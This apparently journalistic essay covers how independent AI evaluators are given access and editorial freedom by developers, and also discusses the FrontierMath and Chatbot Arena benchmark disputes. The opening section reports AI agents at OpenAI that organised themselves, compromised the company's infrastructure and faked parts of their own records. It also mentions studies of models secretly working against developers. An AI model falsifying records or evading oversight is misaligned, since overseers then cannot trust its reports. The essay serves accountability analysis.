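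OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, to investigate. They published their findings in late August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR had just published a list of what such an investigation would need, which, according to The Decoder, included searching the training data to see how often similar incidents had happened before. OpenAI's terms were much narrower. The company set the dates the researchers could examine and excluded earlier incidents in training and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, thought that compromise was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

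The researchers could describe the scope and terms of their work in general, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. OpenAI also limited them to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased others. Their private report to OpenAI had more than 100 verbatim extracts. METR took no fee, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI had planned for the researchers to spend two days on its premises. They raised questions about the data in their first report, and OpenAI invited them back. They then noted in a second report that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back again and gave them a fuller set of transcripts. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that the researchers understood the complex way the agents had organised themselves only on the last of their six days. An evaluator's freedom to report what it hasn't seen is therefore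 quite valuable, because OpenAI had to choose between supplying the missing transcripts and letting METR tell the public that they were missing.

In a footnote, the researchers wrote that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this affected "judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redacting it. They stood by their substantive claims. They had also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. In another report, METR disclosed that its work with unreleased models and the free computing it received gave it a reason to stay on good terms with developers.

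The researchers' motive was only partly selfish, since the public also loses if developers stop inviting investigators. But a reader can't tell whether they softened an adjective or dropped a paragraph. The facts that remained were embarrassing enough to suggest that METR hadn't hidden the main findings. For instance, the agents had successfully faked parts of the record in roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. The researchers are more likely to have softened the tone and left out points they decided weren't worth an argument.

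### Two promises and a letter

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay setting out a plan to slow AI development. Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for other companies. The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026) quotes Amodei's promise of "permanent, employee-level access" for outside evaluators, who would check whether Anthropic followed its safety measures, report on incidents and assess models during training. The word "permanent" also appears in the headline of Nolan's report, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026).

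Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that under Amodei's terms, evaluators would get desks, badges, company laptops and direct contact with staff. They could publish without Anthropic's editorial control, although Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied the same day that "employee-like access" for independent evaluators was a great idea and that OpenAI would do the same. His post, reproduced in CzechCrunch's *Schopnosti AI začaly děsit i šéfy firem, které ji vyvíjí*, gave no terms.

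On 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on minimum conditions for embedded evaluation. The signatories asked for at least the following:

1. Evaluators are independent and have full editorial control. No frontier AI company owns or governs them, they have no other significant business with such companies, and no payment depends on what they find. They disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest.
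2. Each developer embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them report where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the developer's board. Developers keep nondisclosure agreements narrow. They redact only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
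4. Developers don't retaliate against unflattering work, including through lawsuits, and evaluators have funding that they can count on even then.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except to data belonging to customers and other third parties. This includes candid one-on-one conversations with staff.

The letter's third condition lets developers redact intellectual property, including trade secrets, from a published report, but the fifth condition has no exception that would let them withhold it from the evaluator.

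More than 200 researchers had signed the letter by October, including Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks. But its demands are addressed to developers, and the evaluators who signed didn't promise to refuse worse terms. Three leaders of Transluce and an engineer at SecureBio signed in a personal capacity. Both organisations later accepted terms well below the letter's minimum. They broke no promise, but developers will know next time that the minimum is negotiable.

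### Faculty and the White House accord

In mid-September, Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly and has discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. Anthropic and Accenture have also had a joint business group since December 2025, which promotes Anthropic's tools to other firms.

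The Forum's conditions would allow the fee by itself, as long as it didn't depend on the findings. The joint business conflicts with those conditions because the letter rules out other significant commercial dealings. If Faculty reported that Claude was unsafe, Accenture might find it harder to sell Claude to its clients. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed this potential conflict of interest.

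Anthropic has proposed that legislation set stricter rules. The Decoder reports that the proposal would require large developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. A rating and assignment system would stop developers from seeking out a lenient evaluator. Accenture seems unlikely to qualify as the independent evaluator.

On 29 September, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA agreed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. One of its four safety measures was to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it had no rules on how the reviews should work, who counted as independent, or what evaluators could publish, so a developer could hire one consultant for a week and say it had complied.

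### The October dispute over editorial control

In mid-October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said that, as of 5 October, both companies still wanted strict editorial control. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

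Both companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic said the description didn't fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while those evaluators learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It redacted confidential information as standard practice, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

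The disagreement is partly about what counts as editorial control. A developer that can remove anything "confidential" doesn't need to approve the whole text to control what is published, because most of what an embedded evaluator learns is confidential. Reuters saw an existing contract that barred the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Under such a contract, the developer could remove the evidence for a conclusion without changing the conclusion itself.

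In the same period, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. A spokesperson said they had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputed that account and said close collaboration with independent safety organisations remained a core part of its work.

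Both sides could be right about the facts, because an employee can break a confidentiality policy by telling an evaluator something the evaluator needs to know. Outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI treated the researchers fairly without seeing what they shared and what the policy allowed. Staff who remain at OpenAI don't know whether the treatment was fair either, so their safest course is to say less to evaluators.

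### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic published its terms on 15 October. Six METR employees had received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The access excluded customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic told staff they could share other information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk.

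Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that the two sides defined beforehand. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, if it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

METR's team is in the top tier of a three-tier system. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but have similar rights to publish. Those in the bottom tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval before publishing. SecureBio, in the bottom tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards.

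Anthropic also said that an evaluator of frontier models needs expertise, independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish. SecureBio doesn't have freedom to publish, so the bottom tier falls short of Anthropic's own list. Anthropic's reason for this, that new evaluators need time to learn how its models work, justifies a right to correct mistakes before publication but not a right to stop publication.

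### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors might receive, depending on the assessment. The list includes source code, training data, monitoring systems, versions of models saved during training, and discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible.

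Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. Transluce has six weeks to check the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings.

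The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the announcements at length in his newsletter thezvi, thought all four assessments were worth doing but fell short of what Altman had promised. They are short, and none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. METR can choose what to look for within the training run, but it can't follow a problem into another run without a new agreement.

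Goodfire's independence is also open to question. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire refused. The refusal counts somewhat in Goodfire's favour, but the arrangement looks more like contract work than an inspection, and counting it as one of four independent checks on OpenAI would be a mistake.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Those messages would show evaluators what staff tell each other when they aren't preparing an answer for an outsider. Mother Jones also objected that in many cases OpenAI approves the individual members of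 the evaluators' teams.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. There are no formal standards, but the Forum had published its minimum conditions two months earlier.

### How the terms compare

Anthropic's agreement with METR and OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research are the easiest to compare, because the parties described both in some detail.

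| Condition in the September letter | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Access like that of senior risk staff | Mostly, but not to model architecture | No: selected models, data and records |
| Candid one-on-one talks with staff | Staff may share information as with a colleague | Freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Editorial control | Anthropic has no veto | OpenAI can't redact a finding for being unfavourable, but Apollo can't freely publish what staff say |
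| Narrow grounds for redaction | Narrow categories that both sides know in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions |
| Freedom to disclose limits | METR may criticise redactions | Apollo may explain how redactions and refusals affect its conclusions |

Under Apollo's rules on employees, OpenAI keeps a list of approved staff. If someone who isn't on the list contacts the assessors, the assessors must bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation. They can also ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. They can publish what any employee tells them only if OpenAI formally attests to it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

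Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team switched off a monitoring system for a weekend. If the engineer is on the list, Apollo can ask for the logs and publish if they confirm the story. If OpenAI doesn't provide the logs, Apollo can ask for an attestation, and OpenAI must either confirm the story or accept that Apollo will report a refusal. This is a reasonable way to handle hearsay, since engineers can be wrong about what happened on another team. How well it works depends on how much Apollo can say about the refusal. "OpenAI declined to confirm a statement about whether monitoring was always on" would alarm readers, but "OpenAI declined some attestations" probably wouldn't.

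If the engineer isn't on the list, OpenAI learns about the approach before Apollo learns what the engineer wanted to say. Few people would report a colleague's misconduct under those conditions, especially soon after the dismissals. The list does more harm than the attestation rule because Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI refuses an attestation, but can't tell them about conversations that never took place.

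Published terms can't show whether an evaluator is safe from retaliation, but secure funding helps protect it. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it could survive losing access to either company. The short agreements are riskier because the evaluators will be writing their reports shortly before OpenAI decides whether to renew. Apollo's agreement ends after four months and Transluce's after six weeks.

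### The developers' case for secrecy

The developers' rules for outside assessment start from a different premise than the evaluators' letter. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers unrelated to the AI Evaluator Forum, published a report on its members' practices. The report lists three reasons to bring in outsiders: to confirm the developer's own tests, to test the same claims with different methods, and to add expertise the developer's staff lacks. Transluce's work at OpenAI mostly confirms the developer's tests, METR's uses different methods, and Goodfire's mostly adds expertise.

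The report lists independent judgement as a feature of a good assessment, but it leaves developers to decide when to involve assessors and how deeply, based on the model, the risk and the assessor's qualifications. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives reasons for outside testing, including validating the company's safety claims and guarding against blind spots. In September 2026, OpenAI said that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing. It also said that assessors should disclose their methods and conflicts of interest and keep control of their findings, while developers should protect sensitive information.

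Agreeing on the scope beforehand lets a developer prepare the right data and staff. It works badly when nobody yet knows where the problem is, as at Hugging Face, where the investigators' view of the incident changed substantially over six days. A better rule would be to agree on a starting scope and, if the developer refuses a request to widen it, let the evaluator publish that request.

The developers' main argument is that an evaluator who sees how one company trains its models could take trade secrets to a rival, perhaps without meaning to. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic said it withheld model architecture from METR because evaluators may also work for other companies. It also said that some details of its safety work could help malicious actors.

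The worry is plausible. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. In August it disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models earlier in the year and later probed its public infrastructure. METR believes they got no sensitive information. Companies were also discussing whether their own employees should watch embedded teams at work, and whether to bar evaluators from working at two developers at the same time.

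Those precautions differ a lot in how much they hinder the evaluation. Having an employee in the room would make candid interviews impossible. A ban on individuals working at two developers at once would be much less harmful, though a small field might run short of people. As another precaution, Anthropic's arrangement with METR prevents METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects from seeing the embedded team's work. This reduces the risk of leaks, but those colleagues can't check the team's reasoning.

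Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI employee, argues that outside assessors already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about intellectual property. This is a good argument against denying evaluators all access to trade secrets. It is a weaker argument for publication, since an inspector can read a secret design without publishing it.

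Most redactions may be harmless. In a review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, METR (2026) examined all five of the company's redactions, four of which Anthropic had labelled as protecting intellectual property. METR thought that one of the four contained no intellectual property but was still commercially sensitive, and concluded that publishing the passages would have done Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk. These are only five redactions, by one company that had chosen to cooperate. But METR could tell readers whether the hidden text mattered because it had read it, which is a good reason to let evaluators see more than they can publish.

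### Whether criticism changed the terms

Anthropic's terms for METR showed the clearest improvement. In spring 2026, Anthropic could veto METR's review of the company's argument about automated research. Since October, Anthropic has had no veto over METR's embedded work. Other developers' terms for METR had also been restrictive. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating developers approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

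The Forum's letter can't have caused Anthropic to give up editorial control in principle, because Amodei had promised six days earlier that it would. Reuters' story didn't start the shift in the negotiations either, because one source dated the shift to 8 October at the latest, several days before the story was published, though Anthropic may have known by then that a reporter was asking questions. The letter could have helped evaluators hold Anthropic to Amodei's promise, but they could also have relied on the promise itself. METR had also been aiming for redactions without a veto since spring.

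Anthropic may have changed its position less than Reuters' account suggests. Its published tiers let METR publish freely and require newcomers to get approval, and it described its position to Reuters in the same way. If that was its position all along, it could have demanded strict control over one evaluator and almost none over another in the same week. Outsiders can't tell whether it changed its position, because the sources were anonymous and Anthropic's drafts are private.

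METR had the right to comment on redactions before the dispute and had already done so in March. OpenAI's practice was less consistent. In July and August, METR and Redwood tested its system for monitoring internal agents and gave it a 61-page report, but agreed to publish only a broad summary. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. They said they expected more transparency in future. Yet their report on Hugging Face, from the same summer, opens with a statement about redactions. Apollo's right to explain redactions in November is therefore an improvement on one of OpenAI's earlier arrangements, but not a new concession.

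Broader public pressure probably did matter. The September promises followed the Hugging Face incident and public resignations by researchers with links to Anthropic. OpenAI said its November agreements supported its commitments under the White House accord. By then the Federal Trade Commission had also opened an inquiry into AI developers, and both companies were preparing for possible stock market listings. With so many pressures within three months, outsiders cannot isolate the effect of the evaluators' letter.

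Criticism did not get OpenAI to match Altman's promise before it signed. Balesni recalled watching evaluators negotiate over small improvements in access during the week of the dismissals, and asking colleagues why anyone was negotiating when Altman had already committed OpenAI publicly. After the November announcement, OpenAI answered its critics with a general promise to deepen the relationships. Transluce expects broader access in a follow-on assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, including information on how test results affect model release decisions. But OpenAI had included that plan in the announcement, before the critics responded.

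## Two benchmark disputes: FrontierMath and Chatbot Arena

In early 2025, outsiders revealed that two evaluators had not fully disclosed their arrangements with developers. Both run benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI models. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, had let OpenAI pay for and own the core of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, had let large developers test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best one's score. Any punishment was up to the evaluators' funders, clients and users.

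### OpenAI's hidden role in FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath on 7 November 2024. Its main attraction was that the problems were new and unpublished, so models couldn't have learned the answers in training. More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems and signed nondisclosure agreements to keep them secret, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with 2% for the best earlier model.

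That day Epoch AI also posted a fifth version of its paper on the benchmark, with a line thanking OpenAI for its support. The first four versions hadn't mentioned OpenAI. The new line didn't reveal that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions.

An Epoch AI contractor using the name Meemi drew attention to this in January in a LessWrong forum post called *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Meemi had compared the versions of the paper and had heard second-hand that OpenAI had the problems and answers. Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, confirmed most of what Meemi had written in a reply, and Fortune (2025) reported the apology.

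Epoch AI then published the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch AI could test any model on them and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI as the sponsor, and had asked before the November launch but got an answer only shortly before the o3 announcement. The public therefore waited about six weeks to learn that OpenAI was involved, and another month to learn what OpenAI had received.

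The mathematicians had the strongest complaint, because Epoch AI told only some of them that an AI company was paying. The contract allowed it to tell them all, even if it couldn't say which company. Carina Hong, a mathematician, spoke to six major contributors who hadn't known that OpenAI would have exclusive access. Most weren't sure they would have taken part if they had known, according to TechCrunch's *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025).

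OpenAI's access also made the o3 result harder to trust. A developer that has the problems and solutions can train a model on them. It can also test each draft of a model on the problems and keep the changes that raise the score, without training on them. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material, but that agreement didn't cover the second use. An OpenAI researcher, Nat McAleese, said the company hadn't used the data to guide o3's development. That may well be true, since OpenAI had had the problems for only a few months, but outsiders couldn't verify it.

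A set of problems whose solutions OpenAI had never seen would have helped settle the matter. Besiroglu's first reply implied that one existed. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote at about the same time that the team was still developing it, and that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for OpenAI's score until it had run its own test. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, called the messages about this set "muddled" and pointed out that OpenAI would own even these problems. Under the final terms, OpenAI would get the 50 questions without the answers. This gives limited protection, because a company with the questions can pay mathematicians to answer them.

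Epoch AI doesn't seem to have broken any written rule. It kept to its contract, and AEF-1, with its condition on disclosing conflicts of interest, came almost a year later. But it broke researchers' ordinary expectation that a paper names its funders and that contributors know who will own their work.

### Epoch AI's new rules and later income

Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to publish both. These promises are specific enough for an outsider to check, and Epoch AI has visibly kept them on later mathematics projects. It named the funder, Schmidt Sciences, in the first line of its *FrontierMath* announcement for a new set of unsolved problems. The programs that check proposed solutions are available for a fee, on the same terms for everyone.

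Epoch AI's funding page lists donations of $70,000 or more with their amounts, but it lists clients without the amounts they paid, so readers can't work out OpenAI's share of its income. One LessWrong commenter estimated that FrontierMath had cost between $400,000 and $2 million. The page does disclose that Epoch AI itself invests in AI and semiconductor stocks. Many evaluators could complete their conflict-of-interest statements without mentioning such investments.

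The dispute had no visible effect on Epoch AI's income. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gave $8.5 million in general support in April 2025, about twice its grant a year earlier, and $22.7 million in October 2026. Google DeepMind and xAI became clients for model evaluations in 2025. OpenAI returned as a client in 2026, for work that included an audit of the FrontierMath data. People also kept using the benchmark. In January 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reported a record score, this time from tests that Epoch AI had run itself.

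Even so, some mathematicians may have turned down later invitations, and some donors may have given less than they otherwise would have. A funding page would show neither, and money for AI evaluation was growing so fast that nobody would notice a modest loss.

Errors in FrontierMath turned out to be a more serious problem than its funding. In June 2026, after its own AI-assisted review flagged the errors, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Outsiders had little chance of finding these errors because nearly all the problems were secret. Even full compliance with a rule on disclosing sponsors wouldn't have revealed them.

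### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a project by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and the group LMSYS. A company now called Arena runs it. Visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method also used to rank players in sports. On the usual scale, if models A and B have scores *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub>, the chance that A wins a vote is

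1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>)

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 20 points about 53%.

The critics included researchers at Cohere, a developer whose models competed on the leaderboard. They noticed that one of their models was appearing in fewer votes than they expected, and asked the organisers about it in November 2024. The organisers' discussions with them revealed that some developers were privately testing several versions of a model. With colleagues at Princeton, Stanford and other universities, the researchers collected records of about 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. Five months after first asking the organisers, they published the results in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) and disclosed their own stake in the rankings.

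"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that Meta tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena before releasing its Llama 4 models, and that Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. It reports none from academic laboratories. A developer could look at the private results and release only the version that did best.

Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if the versions are equally good, because each score is partly luck. Singh and colleagues showed this by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling Arena they were identical. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

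How much a developer gains in practice is less clear. Singh and colleagues' simulations don't settle it, and the paper reports them inconsistently. In one place it gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and in another about 50 points from testing 20. The experiment with identical copies allows a rough estimate of the gain from luck. Each score had a margin of about 20 points either way, so the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. That could move a model up several places, but it wouldn't make a weak model look like a leading one. A larger gain would have to come from real differences between versions, such as a chattier style that voters liked.

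Private testing also gave developers more data on what voters ask and prefer. Models from OpenAI and Google received an estimated 20.4% and 19.2% of the data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared 29.7%. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related automated test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They also found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 models to voters, although it officially listed only 47 as retired.

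### Arena's reply

Arena replied that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as capacity allowed. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. By its calculation, a developer that tested 50 versions would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the gain would disappear as new votes came in. It added that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error, and that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human voters.

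Arena was right that the simulations overstated the effect of luck. Its argument that the gains fade is weaker, because it had been announcing scores once a model had 2,000 votes, including votes from private testing. People therefore saw the inflated score at launch, when a new model gets the most attention. Arena also objected that open models had 40.9% of the activity, not the 8.8% it attributed to the paper. But the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Singh and colleagues' estimates for all open models add up to 38.6%, so the two sides hardly disagree on this point.

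Whether Arena broke its own rules depends on the practice. The policy LMSYS (2024) published let developers test unreleased models anonymously and get the results privately. It didn't mention testing many versions at once, so it didn't forbid it, but few readers would have guessed the scale. Singh and colleagues had a stronger case on model retirements and on how often each model appeared in votes, where they found that Arena hadn't followed its published criteria.

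Meta came closer to plainly breaching Arena's policy, which limited the leaderboard to models that outsiders could use. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that it had customised to please voters, but released a different one. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer and that Meta's reading of the policy "did not match what we expect". Arena published more than 2,000 of the votes, added the released version to the leaderboard and promised to rewrite its rules.

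### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. Arena adopted the one on listing retired models and part of the one on sampling, meaning how often each model appears in votes:

| Recommendation | Arena's rules by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Developers still get private results for unreleased models |
| Cap private versions, for example at three at a time | No cap except Arena's capacity |
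| Retire proprietary and open models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Sample models fairly, giving priority to uncertain scores | "Typically uniform" sampling, with exceptions |
| List every retired model | Public list since June 2025 |

Arena also made its own changes. It labels a score "preliminary" if the votes were cast before the model's release, and keeps the label until enough new votes arrive. This deals with much of the luck in the launch score. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires a developer that wants a score on the leaderboard before full release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the score until it can test the model again, a rule that would have covered a case like Llama 4.

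Arena still allows private testing but has changed the wording of its policy. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, from mid-2025, explicitly allows every developer to test multiple versions. This is an improvement because smaller developers now know they can do it too, but the rules don't require Arena to tell readers how many versions a developer tried before choosing one.

The same policy included a promise to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from 1 July 2025, so that outsiders could reproduce the leaderboard. By 8 September, LMArena had replaced that policy with one that referred only to releasing "a fraction" of its data. An evaluator that writes its own code of conduct can also remove promises from it, and outsiders will notice only if they have kept the old version.

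### Arena's funding and clients after the paper

In 2024, Chatbot Arena's only funding was gifts of money and computing credits. In May 2025, within weeks of the paper, the new company raised $100 million, according to CNA's *AI startup LMArena triples its valuation to $1.7 billion in latest fundraise*. Those investors may have agreed terms before they could read the criticism, but later investors had plenty of time to consider it. The company raised another $150 million in January 2026, and $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). By then its annualised revenue had passed $100 million.

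That revenue comes partly from the companies it ranks. Arena began selling evaluations in September 2025, and Roof and Drew name OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft as customers in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*. Since the dispute, Arena has moved from gifts to a form of issuer-pays, so its conflict of interest is now larger than the one its critics described.

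The paper did damage Arena's standing among researchers. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted it in 2025, and in October 2026 *Why machines will still not rule the world* was still citing its findings as a reason to distrust rankings based on voters' preferences. But Arena loses no revenue when researchers stop trusting its leaderboard. The large developers who pay for evaluations had gained most from private testing, so they had little reason to leave over it. Smaller developers had more reason to leave, but their models would get less attention if they weren't on the leaderboard.

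Arena might have grown even faster without the paper. Researchers who study audit scandals can count the publicly traded companies that leave a disgraced audit firm, but Arena doesn't publish a full list of its clients, and even a full list would leave out companies that decided not to become clients after reading the paper.

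## Codes for individual AI auditors

AEF-1 and the rules that Epoch AI and Arena wrote for themselves apply to organisations. In professions such as medicine and law, the rules apply to individuals instead. A doctor who breaks the profession's rules can lose the right to practise, whoever employs them.

Personal rules would have some advantages in AI evaluation. Staff often move between evaluators and developers, and a disciplinary record would move with them. An employee told to drop an awkward finding could also refuse because they would lose their professional standing if they obeyed. But individuals had little control over what went wrong in the earlier disputes. No engineer at METR could have removed Anthropic's veto over the spring review, and no mathematician at Epoch AI could have made OpenAI agree to be named. Expulsion is also a weaker threat when auditors don't need a licence to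 work.

### The British roadmap

The British government is trying to create a profession of this kind. It calls the work "AI assurance", meaning measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) put the market at more than 524 companies and about 12,500 employees, but found the quality of their work unclear. Some people already held certificates in AI assurance, but none of the certificates came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body.

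The government considered three ways to improve quality:

| Option | What it would vouch for | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | A person's skills and conduct | Needs training courses and an agreed scope for the profession |
| Process certification | A method, such as a way of auditing for bias | Slow, costly and hard to update; may imply a consensus that doesn't exist |
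| Accreditation | A firm's competence | Few standards to accredit firms against |

Mandatory licensing was not among the options. The roadmap comes closest when it says that setting up a regulated industry body and professional standard immediately "may be premature". The government therefore never published a comparison of the harm bad auditors do with the drawbacks of keeping them out. It probably had a practical reason to avoid licensing, since it wanted the market to grow and firms were already struggling to hire. A licence requirement would have reduced the number of auditors before anyone had agreed what an auditor needs to know.

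The government chose the professional route for the near term because it thought the market too immature for the other two. Both depend on technical standards, many of which are new or unfinished. People can agree on rules of conduct for auditors, such as a ban on taking bribes, before they agree how to measure bias. Process certification is also slow. Under the Common Criteria, a security scheme cited in the roadmap, certification took six months to a year on average, and AI developers often release several models in that time.

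Under the plan, a consortium would write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework in its first year, then work towards certification or registration. Auditing would be a useful place to start, because it is more mature than other kinds of assurance. The consortium would also list the information that assurance providers need from their clients, as a basis for guidelines. Auditors can't meet a high standard of care if clients withhold the training data, but guidelines wouldn't oblige clients to hand it over.

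The consortium started work in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap, for an initial one-year term. BCS, the chartered institute for IT, leads it. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* names the other founding members as UKAS, the British Standards Institution (BSI), the National Physical Laboratory, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Chartered Quality Institute and two independent experts. According to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, the code will cover behaviour, independence and accountability, and people will probably show that they follow it by joining a professional register.

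In September 2026 the consortium was still writing the code. techUK's *One year on* (2026), the trade association's programme for a conference that month, described work on the code and skills framework as under way and said that the field had no professional body to set and uphold standards. techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* also describes the consortium's work as in progress. The National Physical Laboratory had launched a Centre for AI Measurement. An £11 million fund for new assurance methods was due to take applications from spring 2026, but the September conference was still going to discuss what the fund should prioritise "as it opens". The roadmap had therefore produced institutions and drafts, but no rules for auditors were in force.

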